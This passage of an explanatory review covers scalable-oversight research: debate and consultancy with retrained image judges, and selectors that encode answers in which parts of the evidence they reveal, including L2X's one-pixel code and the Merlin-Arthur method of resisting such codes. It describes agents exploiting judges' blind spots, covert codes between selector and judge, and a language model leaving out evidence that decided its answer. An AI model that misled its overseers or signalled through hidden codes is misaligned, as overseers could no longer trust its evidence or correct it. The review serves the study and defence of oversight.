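| Symmetric, two turns | 58.41 | 57.85 | 93.80 | 94.26 |
| Symmetric, four turns | 58.55 | 57.77 | 88.62 | 88.19 |
| Late commitment, two turns | 87.83 | 86.80 | 88.08 | 92.11 |
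| Late commitment, four turns | 81.35 | 72.48 | 84.61 | 86.43 |

A random-view judge classifies 60.59% of these images correctly when it sees one random mask, so training on chosen evidence helped a great deal. Consultancy did best, perhaps partly because the consultant chose all four cells. The positions of the cells may also have revealed something about the class, apart from their contents.

Because of the loophole in the symmetric rule, judge accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below the random-view judge's, while the first agent still chose the right class about 94% of the time with two turns. The first agent has to avoid any class that a rival could beat, which usually leads it to the right one. But once the opponent agrees, neither agent shows the judge why the answer is right.

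When the judge knew which agent had revealed each cell, its accuracy was 5.3 points higher in the two-turn asymmetric debate and 11.5 points higher in the four-turn one. This fits the theory's requirement that a judge know an adversary chose some of its evidence. A less interesting explanation, which the researchers mention, is that the judge may have used the identities mainly to work out which digit the first agent was defending.

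The selection figures give another reason for caution. Shuffling the identities lowered the first agent's accuracy in only two of the six debates, by at most 1.2 points, and raised it in the other four. The identities helped the judge read the evidence but did not make the agents' answers more reliable, and the reliability of those answers matters more when debate is used for training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) likewise argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods from an alignment perspective.

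### A judge that also sees the claim

Hiding the claim is artificial, since a person overseeing an AI system would normally see its answer. So the researchers trained judges that also receive the first agent's class, and the opponent's class if the rule includes one. These judges still assign a probability to each of the ten classes and are still trained to predict the true one.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, MNIST | Judge accuracy, whitened FashionMNIST |
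|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.42 | 75.46 |
| Asymmetric, two turns | 93.34 | 75.26 |
| Symmetric, two turns | 94.02 | 76.10 |
| Late commitment, two turns | 94.07 | 75.38 |
| Asymmetric, four turns | 88.91 | 65.47 |
| Symmetric, four turns | 88.29 | 67.54 |
| Late commitment, four turns | 88.78 | 66.79 |

Selection accuracy was within 0.13 points of judge accuracy in every case, because the judge had mostly learned to accept the claim. The judge still gives the agent an incentive to be right. Training penalises the judge for accepting false claims, so it learns to score claims lower when the cells are evidence against them. The agent commits to whichever class will score highest, so it usually does better with the truth. If all claims scored the same, it could name any class. When about 94% of the claims that reach the judge are true, a judge with four cells can seldom improve on them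 by disagreeing.

Retraining works only as far as the judge can tell true claims from false ones. On whitened FashionMNIST, a quarter of the claims were still wrong, although a network that saw the whole image was right 97% of the time. The loop can converge with these errors in place, because a judge that has learned all it can from four cells cannot correct them.

Shuffling the identities no longer had a consistent effect, changing judge accuracy by between −1.8 and +2.4 points. This supports the idea that judges who couldn't see the claim had used the identities partly to infer it. The judges that saw claims were also smaller networks, so the comparison isn't exact, and the drop from 95.79% to 94.42% in consultancy doesn't show that seeing the claim does harm.

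### A judge that only says whether the claim is correct

The third design seems the most natural for a debate. The judge had a single output, its confidence that the first agent's claim was correct, and the agents tried to raise or lower it. With ten of the 13 judges trained this way, the agents' accuracy at choosing the right class fell to between 9.8% and 10.3%, which is chance for ten classes. The best of the other three reached 20.4%. The judge's training loss still fell steadily throughout.

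The researchers conclude that a judge should train on exactly what the protocol is supposed to produce, here a probability for each possible answer. A calculation suggests how the loss could fall while the answers remained useless. Suppose the agent names classes at random, so that one claim in ten is true. A judge that always reports a confidence of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a judge that always reports 0.5, but it has learned only that claims are usually false. Because every claim gets the same score, the agent gains nothing by making true claims, and most claims remain false.

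This doesn't work for a ten-way classifier, because guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The classifier also learns more from each mistake. When an agent calls a 3 an 8, the classifier learns that the image is a 3, whereas the yes-or-no judge learns only that it isn't an 8.

The verifiers that Anil and colleagues trained also gave yes-or-no answers but did not collapse. This is probably because their prover always defended the same answer, so the data fixed how often that answer was right. In the image study, the agent chose its own claim, and nothing stopped the share of true claims from falling.

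A milder version of the problem appeared in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), where language models checked whether computer programs met their specifications. The researchers trained each verifier only on the exchanges in which its verdict had been correct. Both in debate and when working alone, the verifier accepted few programs at first and even fewer as training went on. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true answer during training greatly reduced this drift.

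The ten-way design works for images because there are ten possible answers. The researchers don't know how to extend it to a maths problem whose answer could be any of a thousand integers, let alone to a free-form question. They could ask the judge for the probability that each debater's answer is correct and reward the judge for accuracy, but they have not tried this.

### More search starts to help

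As a consultant searched harder for favourable evidence, its answers got worse if the judge was frozen but better if the judge was retrained. In a separate set of runs on whitened FashionMNIST, the consultant's selection accuracy rose from 73.57% when it searched 324 random masks per image to 76.58% when it searched 1,296. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 44.94% with 144 masks to 46.98% with 1,296.

When the judge keeps training, it loses the blind spots that the agent exploits most, so a longer search is more likely to find informative evidence. In each run, the judge trained against an agent with the same search budget, so the improvement reflects the judge and agent training together and doesn't show that a judge trained against a weak searcher could cope with a strong one. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

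Using 1,296 masks, the consultant with a retrained judge also beat a random-view judge averaged over the same number of masks. The margin was 12 points on whitened FashionMNIST but less than one point on CIFAR-10.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for frozen judges. The frozen judges faced agents that searched all 58,905 masks or worked through the complete game, whereas the retrained judges faced agents that saw only a sample. For any class, the best of 1,296 random masks ranks about 45th among all the masks on average, and the best of 324 ranks about 180th. Some of the retrained judges' apparent robustness could therefore be due to weaker opponents.

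Anil and colleagues warn about a related problem. A verifier can score well in training because it has learned to spot its prover's "tell", an accidental feature of the messages that correlates with false claims, and it may fail when a new prover's messages lack that feature. This is why they froze their verifiers and then gave the provers more resources. The same test would suit the image judges, with the retrained judge frozen and the agents free to search every mask, but the image study doesn't report one.

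### No clear advantage for debate

Once the judge was trained, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. On MNIST with claims visible, the best debate reached 94.07% and consultancy 94.42%. On CIFAR-10, in runs where both methods searched 144 masks, a two-turn debate led by 45.99% to 44.94%, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant. On whitened FashionMNIST, the two-turn symmetric debate led by only 0.77 points in selection accuracy, and it was the best of several debates tried.

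This fits the view that the opponent acts mainly as a regulariser. After retraining, many of the misleading masks no longer fool the judge, so an opponent has fewer errors to prevent.

However, the equal search budget may have put debate at a disadvantage. The consultant picked from 1,296 complete masks, which is 2.2% of the possible ones. In a two-turn debate, the first agent picked from 36 pairs of cells and the opponent from 36 replies to each. That also makes 1,296 plays, but they cover only 0.37% of the possible ones. In a four-turn debate, each agent picked from six cells at a time, and the plays covered 0.09%.

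The researchers were puzzled that two-turn debates nearly always beat four-turn debates, by about ten points on whitened FashionMNIST. Sampling may also explain this gap, since selection accuracy in the two versions differed by less than half a point with exact search against frozen judges. The judges with shuffled identities received the cells in the same format in both versions and showed the same two-turn advantage, so the format of the evidence is probably not the cause.

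Debate also had little room to improve on MNIST, since consultancy was already within five points of the whole-image network. The researchers recommend checking beforehand whether a consultant's best strategy is deceptive. If honesty already earns the consultant the highest reward, an opponent has nothing to correct. Whitened FashionMNIST is the more informative case, because consultancy fell more than 20 points short there and debate still did not close the gap.

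The researchers leave open whether debate is better than consultancy in general. Their judges were small networks, and larger ones looking at more complicated images might make better use of an opponent. The experiments also had no verbal arguments, which help a judge that can see the evidence but can't do all the reasoning. A judge with unlimited computing power but a narrow view of the evidence would gain nothing from arguments, because it could work them out itself from what it saw. Debate may therefore help most when the judge's main limit is reasoning, but these experiments mainly restricted what the judge could see.

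Results with language models are mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate outperformed consultancy in code, logic and maths, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. That supports the idea that the image judges were too simple to benefit. Hammond and Adam-Day trained both sides in their program-checking experiments. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, but the two that gained most, at around 11%, had no opposing prover. Debate was particularly good at reducing the number of programs the verifier got wrong every time, once the researchers had corrected the drift towards rejection.

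The result's practical importance depends on how much people can train the judge. The researchers say their loop does not simulate a realistic protocol, because real judging ultimately rests on human judgement, which nobody can retrain at every step. A judge that can learn only a little from each debate would fall between the frozen and retrained judges, and an opposing debater might still protect it from errors that training had not corrected.

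## When the choice of evidence becomes a code

A judge that trains on chosen evidence learns to interpret the choice as well as the contents. Some of what it learns is sound, for example that a lawyer who shows a weak exhibit probably had nothing better. But it can also learn a private signal. Suppose that over many practice trials, the jurors and the person selecting the exhibits come to use an odd-numbered first report to mean that the factory was well run. The jurors could then reach a verdict without reading any of the reports, and it would be exactly as accurate as the selector's opinion.

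In encoding, the selector conveys the answer through its choice of which parts to reveal, rather than through what those parts contain. The clearest examples come from research on explaining classifiers, where the selector and the judge are often trained together and share a goal.

### A digit from one pixel

L2X and INVASE, two popular explanation methods, each train a pair of networks. The selector takes the whole input and selects a few parts. The predictor, which plays the role of the judge, receives only those parts and predicts the class. Users then treat the selected parts as the explanation.

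Write $q_\beta(m \mid x)$ for the selector's rule and $J_\theta(y \mid m, m \odot x)$ for the probability that the predictor gives to the true class $y$. Joint training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q_\beta(m \mid x)}\Big[\log J_\theta(y \mid m,\, m \odot x) - \lambda\,|m|\Big],$$

where $|m|$ is the number of parts shown and $\lambda$ is a charge for each one. (L2X sets a fixed limit instead of a charge.)

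This objective doesn't require the predictor to use the revealed values. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never shows more than one feature. The selector classifies the image itself and indicates the class by which position it reveals. It could show pixel 3 for a "three" and pixel 7 for a "seven", and the predictor would need only a lookup table from positions to classes. Showing a second pixel would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, which is already perfect.

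The choice of evidence can carry more than enough information for such a code. Naming one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, while choosing one pixel out of 784 can carry 9.6 bits, and choosing 4 cells out of 36, as in the small-image debates, can carry 15.8. If the input leaves some doubt about the class, the selector can use the spare masks to signal how much doubt there is.

Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST digits. For each method, they used the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within five points of a network given the whole image. For L2X, that setting showed a single pixel, from which the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The colour of a black-or-white pixel allows only two different guesses, so with ten roughly equally common digits, colour alone gives at most about 20% accuracy. Most of the information must have come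 from the pixel's position.

### A judge that never learned the code

To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate judge that trains only on random masks. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\log J_\eta(y \mid r,\, r \odot x)\Big],$$

where a coin toss decides whether the mask $r$ shows each feature. EVAL-X is a random-view judge, so it has had no opportunity to learn that pixel 3 means "three".

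Their own explanation method, REAL-X, applies the same idea during training. The predictor trains only on random masks, and the selector trains to get good predictions from it:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log J_\theta(y \mid r, r \odot x)\big], \qquad \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q_\beta}\big[\log J_\theta(y \mid m, m \odot x) - \lambda |m|\big].$$

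They also built a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the two networks jointly. The table gives percentage accuracy on MNIST. A network given whole images scored 97.8%.

| Method | Predictor trains on | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | The selector's masks | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | The selector's masks | 93.1 | 50.3 |
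| BASE-X | The selector's masks | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | Random masks | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The L2X score of 11.4% is about what EVAL-X would get by answering "1" every time, since 1 is the most common digit in the test set. INVASE's fall is harder to interpret. Its selector showed much the same pixels whatever the digit, so its choice of pixels could encode less about the digit. EVAL-X was trained mostly on images with about half the pixels visible, so part of the fall may come from its limited training on sparser masks. BASE-X and REAL-X are easier to compare because they differ mainly in joint training. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by showing only a few pixels or none.

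REAL-X also lost about seven points, although its predictor never trained on the selector's masks. Some of this loss is probably due to the winner's curse, since the selector learned to pick views that its own predictor scored too favourably, and EVAL-X makes different mistakes. Keeping the judge independent of the selector therefore prevents a code, but the selector can still exploit the judge's errors, as it can with any frozen judge.

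When the task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, which is close to chance. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's was 3.57. L2X's selections were of little use to the radiologists because they did not know its code.

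### Leakage through the shape of the mask

A code can appear even when nobody trains a selector to produce one. In the remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, the deletions depend on the image, so their shape can reveal the class to the retrained classifier. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, ROAR deletes it, and the retrained classifier infers the side from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution method scores poorly even though it found the right pixels.

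To measure this leakage, they trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs from the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given full images. Nobody had rewarded the attribution method for signalling the class, but its masks came from a classifier that had processed the whole picture, and they evidently preserved much of the class information that classifier had extracted.

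Rong and colleagues separate the sources of information with an identity. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask, $x'$ for the altered image and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

$$I(x';C) \;=\; I(C;x' \mid M) \;+\; I(C;M) \;-\; I(C;M \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image, and it offsets the second when the image hides the mask well. If every deleted pixel has the same fill colour, the image shows which pixels were deleted, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the leakage from the mask.

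A debate judge is always in that position because it receives the mask as an input. Rong and colleagues use interpolation to hide the mask, which would not suit a debate because the judge needs to know which parts are hidden. Park and colleagues add that the method relies on properties of images and doesn't work for other kinds of data. *Don't be fooled* (2023) instead recommends the EVAL-X approach of training a single evaluator on random masks, because a retrained evaluator can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

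Retrained accuracy can mislead even without a code. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) blurred attribution maps before using them to rank pixels. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier it came from. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did in 76. Blurring improved the score slightly more often in the version of the test that Rong and colleagues had corrected for leakage.

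This seems to be because blurring gathers the deleted pixels into patches, which destroy more of the picture than scattered pixels do. On bird photographs, a retrained classifier was 62.0% accurate after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, but only 5.3% accurate after a random rectangle of the same size was deleted. A retrained judge's accuracy therefore depends on the layout of the revealed parts as well as on how well they were chosen.

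### Full stops in beer reviews

Codes also appear in text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that selects the first word of a review if the review is negative and the last word if it is positive. Another possible code is to select a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other. The paper proposes adding a third network that predicts the label from only the unselected words. Training penalises the selector if this network does nearly as well as the predictor, which reads only the selected words, because that suggests the selector has left out the real evidence.

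This remedy would work badly in a debate with a tight limit on exhibits. When agents reveal 4 cells out of 36, the other 32 will usually be enough to identify the image, whether or not the agents are using a code.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace such codes to a sampling bias. Researchers had treated the selected words $Z$ and labels $Y$ as samples from $P(Y \mid Z)$, but a selector $g$ had chosen the words, so the samples come from $P(Y \mid Z, g)$. For example, full stops are equally common in good and bad reviews, but if the selector happens to pick them slightly more often from good ones, the predictor learns to associate a full stop with a good review. Picking full stops from good reviews then improves the selector's results, so it does this more often. In one example, which Liu, Niu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, a single full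 stop was the whole explanation for a favourable verdict on a beer's appearance.

Their first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A predictor trained on a randomly chosen 10% of each review reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. Random selection can't convey the answer, so that predictor had probably memorised the fragments.

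The second experiment is more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker to pick words from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong answer. It usually succeeded against an ordinary predictor. They then trained the predictor to answer 50–50 on whatever the attacker picked, and the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, as if the predictor were guessing. Once the attacker picks full stops from bad reviews, the predictor can no longer treat a full stop as a sign of praise.

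A successful attack does not always mean there is a code, since a bad review may contain real praise that the attacker can pick. Liu and colleagues show that their training should not make the predictor ignore such praise. The predictor's target is 1 when the selector picks the praise from a good review and 0.5 when the attacker picks it from a bad one. If both happen equally often, the predictor's output settles at 0.75, and it settles higher if praise is more common in good reviews.

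### A definition that covers ordinary advocacy

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. A selection is encoding if, for some views that actually occur, the fact that the selector chose these parts is informative about the answer even after their values are known. In the notation used earlier for debates,

$$P(y \mid x_S, S) \neq P(y \mid x_S).$$

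The same inequality separates a judge that accounts for selection from a random-view judge. When A's advocate shows a black cell because he could find one, his choice counts as encoding under this definition, and a judge that lowers its estimate from 0.60 to 0.544 is using that encoding. The definition therefore covers ordinary advocacy as well as secret codes.

One example shows how hard encoding is to detect. Three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each give 0 or 1. The answer matches $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and matches $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. A selector that may show only one coin checks $c$, then shows $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$. If it shows $a = 1$, a judge that accounts for this rule assigns probability 0.90 to the answer being 1. A random-view judge assigns 0.70, because it allows for the possibility that $a$ is irrelevant.

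ROAR gives this selector a perfect score because deleting the coin that matters leaves nothing to predict from, even though the selector conceals $c$, which determines which coin matters. EVAL-X does better. Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score is never encoding, and in this example that selection shows $c$ and the coin it points to. But when the selector can show only one coin, encoding gets an average log score of −0.44, better than the −0.69 from always showing $c$, which encodes nothing. Debates also limit the number of exhibits, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

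REAL-X has the same weakness. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it always showed the picture that set the label and left out the colour patch.

Puli and colleagues found similar behavior in a language model. They gave Llama 3 short reviews that described a day and a film with one adjective each. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. A judge shown only "hollow" could not tell whether it described the film or the day.

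Their proposed measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S;\, y \mid x_S)\big],$$

where $E_S$ records whether the selector chose the set $S$. With $\alpha = 20$, the value they used, the selector in the coin example scores −2.48, well below the −0.69 for always showing $c$. Using this penalty in a debate would be a mistake, though, because it would also punish a debater for picking its best evidence.

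### When a code does harm

The example of the three black-and-white cells shows the problem with a code. Suppose a helpful selector shows cell 1 when most cells are black and cell 2 when most are white, whatever the colour of the cell it shows. A judge trained with this selector is right 64.8% of the time, as often as if it had seen the whole image. A random-view judge uses only the colour of the cell it sees and is right 60% of the time.

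If the selector reverses the code, the trained judge's accuracy falls to 35.2%, while the random-view judge still scores 60%. The trained judge had gained 4.8 points by relying on a helpful selector, but it now scores 24.8 points below the random-view judge.

Scepticism relies only on the selector's wish to win, whereas a code relies on its goodwill. For example, the judge can infer from a white cell shown by A's advocate that all three are white, because the advocate wants to win. To tell scepticism from a code, it helps to ask whether the selector could have sent the same signal, without putting itself at a disadvantage, if the answer had been different. If it could, the judge is relying on the selector's word, which oversight is supposed to make unnecessary.

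Training a judge on random views prevents it from learning a code, but also from learning that advocates hide unfavourable evidence. On-policy training lets it learn both. Both appear to the judge as differences in how often the selector picks certain parts under each answer, and training rewards the judge for using any difference that predicts the right answer. As long as the selector's behaviour stays the same, accuracy cannot show which of the two the judge relies on.

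### Whether opposed debaters would keep a code

In L2X and similar methods, the selector benefits when the predictor is right, so both gain from a reliable code. A debater instead benefits when the judge picks its answer. If the judge learns that cell 3 means "three", a dishonest agent arguing that an 8 is a 3 can reveal cell 3 as easily as an honest agent can. On-policy training then gives the judge many examples in which cell 3 is misleading, and the judge stops relying on it. Liu and colleagues' attacker breaks codes in the same way. A consultant has no reason to keep a code truthful either, because if each class had its own password, the consultant could use them to make every claim score equally well.

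The symmetric debates in the 2026 study of small images offer some indirect evidence that a code doesn't appear just because agents could use one without penalty. Agents that named the same class had that opportunity, yet the judge did slightly worse than a random-view judge.

However, those agents were search procedures with no memory, so they could not develop habits. Trained debaters are often copies of one model and might share conventions from the start. Any reward that both receive, such as a bonus when the judge is right, would also give them a reason to keep a code.

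The same researchers tested a more explicit channel by letting the agents attach one free bit, a 0 or a 1, to each revealed cell. The bits had no meaning at the start. The judge saw all four bits along with the cells and both agents' claims (in consultancy, the single claim). The debates used the late-commitment rule. For each protocol, they trained one judge with the bits and another without, and let the agents search the same number of masks. The table gives selection accuracy in per cent.

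| Protocol | Whitened FashionMNIST, no bits | Whitened FashionMNIST, bits | CIFAR-10, no bits | CIFAR-10, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.57 | 72.48 | 44.94 | 44.67 |
| Two-turn debate | 71.56 | 71.98 | 45.99 | 45.66 |
| Four-turn debate | 63.84 | 63.77 | 43.98 | 44.33 |

The bits made no consistent difference, and the largest change was a loss of 1.1 points. The agents used them and the judge's output depended on them, but in the debates, 70 to 87% of the information in each of the first agent's bits was about the class it had claimed, which the judge already knew. Once the claim was taken into account, less than 2% of the information in any bit was about the true class. One would expect this from agents trying to win, since bits they can set freely can support a false claim as easily as a true one.

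The result doesn't rule out codes in the masks. The choice of cells could carry much more information than the bits, so a code could have been present both with and without them. The judge also knew the claims, which left little for a code to add. A better place to look for codes is the consultancy in which the judge saw only the cells and still reached 95.79% accuracy on MNIST. Training a network on those masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much of that accuracy the cells' positions could account for.

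### Scoring the evidence with a second judge

EVAL-X suggests a way to check an on-policy judge for codes, though it is untested in debate. Developers would train a separate random-view judge on random masks that reveal as many parts as the debate does, and never on the debaters' selections. After each debate, both judges would assess the same final view. If the on-policy judge were right 95% of the time and the random-view judge 60%, the developers would have good reason to suspect a code.

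Such a gap would not be proof, because sound scepticism also makes the two judges differ. With the three cells and equal priors, the code changed the judge's verdicts but scepticism changed only its confidence, so comparing verdicts should cause fewer false alarms than comparing probabilities. The check can also miss cases like the three-coin example, where both judges give the same answer every time even though the selector has hidden the coin that decided which of the others mattered.

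When the judges disagree, developers could keep the mask but fill the revealed positions with contents from an image of another class. If an on-policy judge still gave its original answer, it would probably be basing that answer on which positions were revealed. But no debater would choose some of these altered views, so a single strange answer would be weak evidence.

The second judge should not influence the debaters' rewards. If debaters were rewarded for persuading it, they would search for its errors too, and it would become another frozen judge they could exploit.

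## Training the judge on hostile selections

A hostile selector, which picks evidence to mislead the judge, can break a code, as Liu and colleagues' attacker did with reviews. It can also expose other errors that a debater could exploit. Adversarial masking trains the judge against such a selector. For each training example, the selector searches for the partial view that most misleads the current judge, and the judge trains on that view with the right answer.

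### Preparing for the worst view

Write $J_y(m)$ for the probability that the judge gives to the true answer $y$ when mask $m$ decides what is visible. Three ways of training a judge differ only in the masks they use:

| Training | Average loss that the judge minimises |
|---|---|
| Random masks | $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,[-\log J_y(r)]$ |
| Masks that a protocol's agents choose | $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[-\log J_y(\pi_\theta(x))]$ |
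| Hostile masks | $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\max_{m}\,-\log J_y(m)]$ |

With random masks, one misleading view among 58,905 hardly affects the loss, so training does little to correct the judge's error on it. Training on the masks that a protocol's agents choose corrects the errors those agents happen to exploit. With hostile masks, the loss for each input depends entirely on its worst view. A judge that kept this loss low would be hard to mislead with any selection, so it wouldn't need information about who had chosen the evidence or why.

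Many inputs contain real evidence for the wrong answer. In the example of the three black-and-white cells, 78.4% of A images have at least one white cell, and a hostile selector will show it. A judge that trusts the colours is then wrong 78.4% of the time. If it learns from these views that white means A, the selector switches to black cells. The judge's safest policy is to answer 50–50 whatever it sees. No selection can then fool it, but its answers are useless. Training therefore needs to mix hostile selections with helpful ones, and the judge needs some way to respond when a view doesn't determine the answer.

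### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) provides both. The design is named after a protocol in complexity theory in which an untrusted prover, Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, Arthur. Here Arthur is the judge, and Merlin selects a few parts of the input to help him name the right class. A second selector, Morgana, selects parts to make him name a wrong one. Arthur sees one selection at a time, without knowing who made it, and can name a class or answer "Don't know!".

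Write $m^+$ for Merlin's mask, $m^-$ for Morgana's, and $J_?$ for the probability that Arthur gives to "Don't know!". Arthur minimises the average of

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big[-\log J_y(m^+)\big] \;+\; \gamma\,\big[-\log\big(J_y(m^-)+J_?(m^-)\big)\big].$$

Merlin tries to make the first bracket small, and Morgana tries to make the second one large. On Morgana's selections, Arthur can keep the second bracket small either by abstaining or by naming the right class. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much resisting her counts in Arthur's training, and Wäldchen and colleagues kept it above one half. They also alternated between training Arthur on whole images and on masked ones.

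A small example shows why abstention matters. Suppose an image of three cells belongs to class A if most are black and to class B if most are white, and a selector reveals two of the cells. Merlin can always show two cells of the majority colour, which proves the class. Morgana can never show two of the minority colour, so at best she can show one of each. If Arthur answers "Don't know!" to mixed pairs, he is never wrong. If he had to name a class, Morgana could fool him on at least three of the eight possible images, whatever fixed rule he used for mixed pairs.

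### Two error rates and a guarantee

Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's selections, so abstaining counts as a failure. Soundness is how often he avoids naming a wrong class on Morgana's selections, so abstaining counts as a success. An Arthur who always abstained would have perfect soundness and zero completeness, so both figures are needed. Let $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ be the completeness and soundness error rates, each taken from the class where it is highest.

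The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. Suppose Merlin reveals part of an image, and a second image is drawn at random from all those with the same values in the same places. Precision is the probability that both images belong to the same class. It equals the probability $P(y \mid x_S)$ that an ideal random-view judge would give to the true class, averaged over Merlin's selections. High precision therefore means that the revealed values are informative regardless of who chose them.

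For two classes, and inputs that each have exactly one right class, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1-\Big(\epsilon_c+\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B}\Big), \qquad r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

Here $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, $\kappa$ describes a quirk of the data, and $\alpha$ compares Morgana's skill at searching with Merlin's. If all three equal 1 and both error rates are 10%, precision is at least 0.8. The selections then carry at least $1-H_b(0.8)=0.28$ bits about the class, compared with the one bit needed to identify one of two equally common classes. $H_b(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

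The proof starts with all the selections Merlin uses to convince Arthur that an image belongs to class A. At least one of them must be available in nearly every A image, or completeness would be low. They must also be rare in B images, because Morgana could use any that appeared there to fool Arthur. As a group, then, these selections are strong evidence for A. The proof does not require optimal players or converged training, because the error rates are measured on a test set.

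### Fish and fruit

The inference from the group to its individual members can fail. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits. One class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture of all six fruits. The other has six pictures with a single fruit each and one of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur believes him. This fails only on the two pictures with six items, one in each class of seven, so both error rates are 1/7.

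Yet no individual fish is evidence for either class, because each one appears in exactly one picture from each class. Precision is 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

Asymmetric feature correlation, $\kappa$, measures how much more tightly a set of features is packed in one class than in the other. Here the six fish share a single picture in one class and are spread over six pictures in the other, so $\kappa = 6$. The theorem then guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is correct but too low to be informative. Assuming $\kappa = 1$ would give a false guarantee of 0.71.

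Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of possible selections per input. For a debate that reveals 4 cells out of 36, that limit is 58,905, far too high to be useful. They can't confirm that any real dataset has a small $\kappa$, but they doubt that large values will cause problems in practice. To exploit a large $\kappa$, Merlin would have to find a suitable set of features, which may be computationally hard, and his strategy would have to carry over from the training images to new ones. *Interactive Classification 3*, a blog post on the method, calls these the computational and learnability barriers.

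Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Neural Concept Verifier*. They point out that neither $\kappa$ nor $\alpha$ can in general be estimated from data, and they use the theorem to motivate the method, not to calculate guarantees. That seems right. Low error rates are good evidence that Merlin's selections are informative, but the number the formula gives depends on two assumptions that are hard to check.

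### What happens without Morgana

Suppose Arthur has to distinguish boats from islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture. Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would soon learn this code. Morgana breaks it by showing the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's best response is then to answer "Don't know!" whenever he is shown sea or sky, even by Merlin. The code no longer helps Merlin, so he has to show part of the boat.

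To test this on handwritten digits, Wäldchen and colleagues measured how much Arthur learned from the choice of pixels beyond what the pixels themselves revealed:

$$\max\Big(0,\; H(y \mid x_S)-\big[H_b(P_e)+P_e\log_2(C-1)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is how uncertain someone would be about the digit if they knew only the pixel values. The bracket is the most uncertainty Arthur can have if he is wrong a fraction $P_e$ of the time with $C$ possible digits. If the first term is larger, he must be getting information from the selection.

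The experiment used the digits 1 to 5 and ten training runs. Without Morgana, the visible pixels became less informative as their number shrank, but Arthur's error rate stayed low, so he and Merlin were using a code. With Morgana and soundness above 95%, the measure fell to zero even for small masks, and Arthur's error rate rose by an amount that reflects how much his earlier accuracy had depended on the code.

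In further runs with only two digits, the researchers measured precision directly by searching the dataset for other images with the same pixels. One selection from a "4" appeared in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a "2" appeared in 16 images, all 2s. The guaranteed precision, calculated with $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ set to about 1, was always below the measured precision. It was close for large masks and far too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits.

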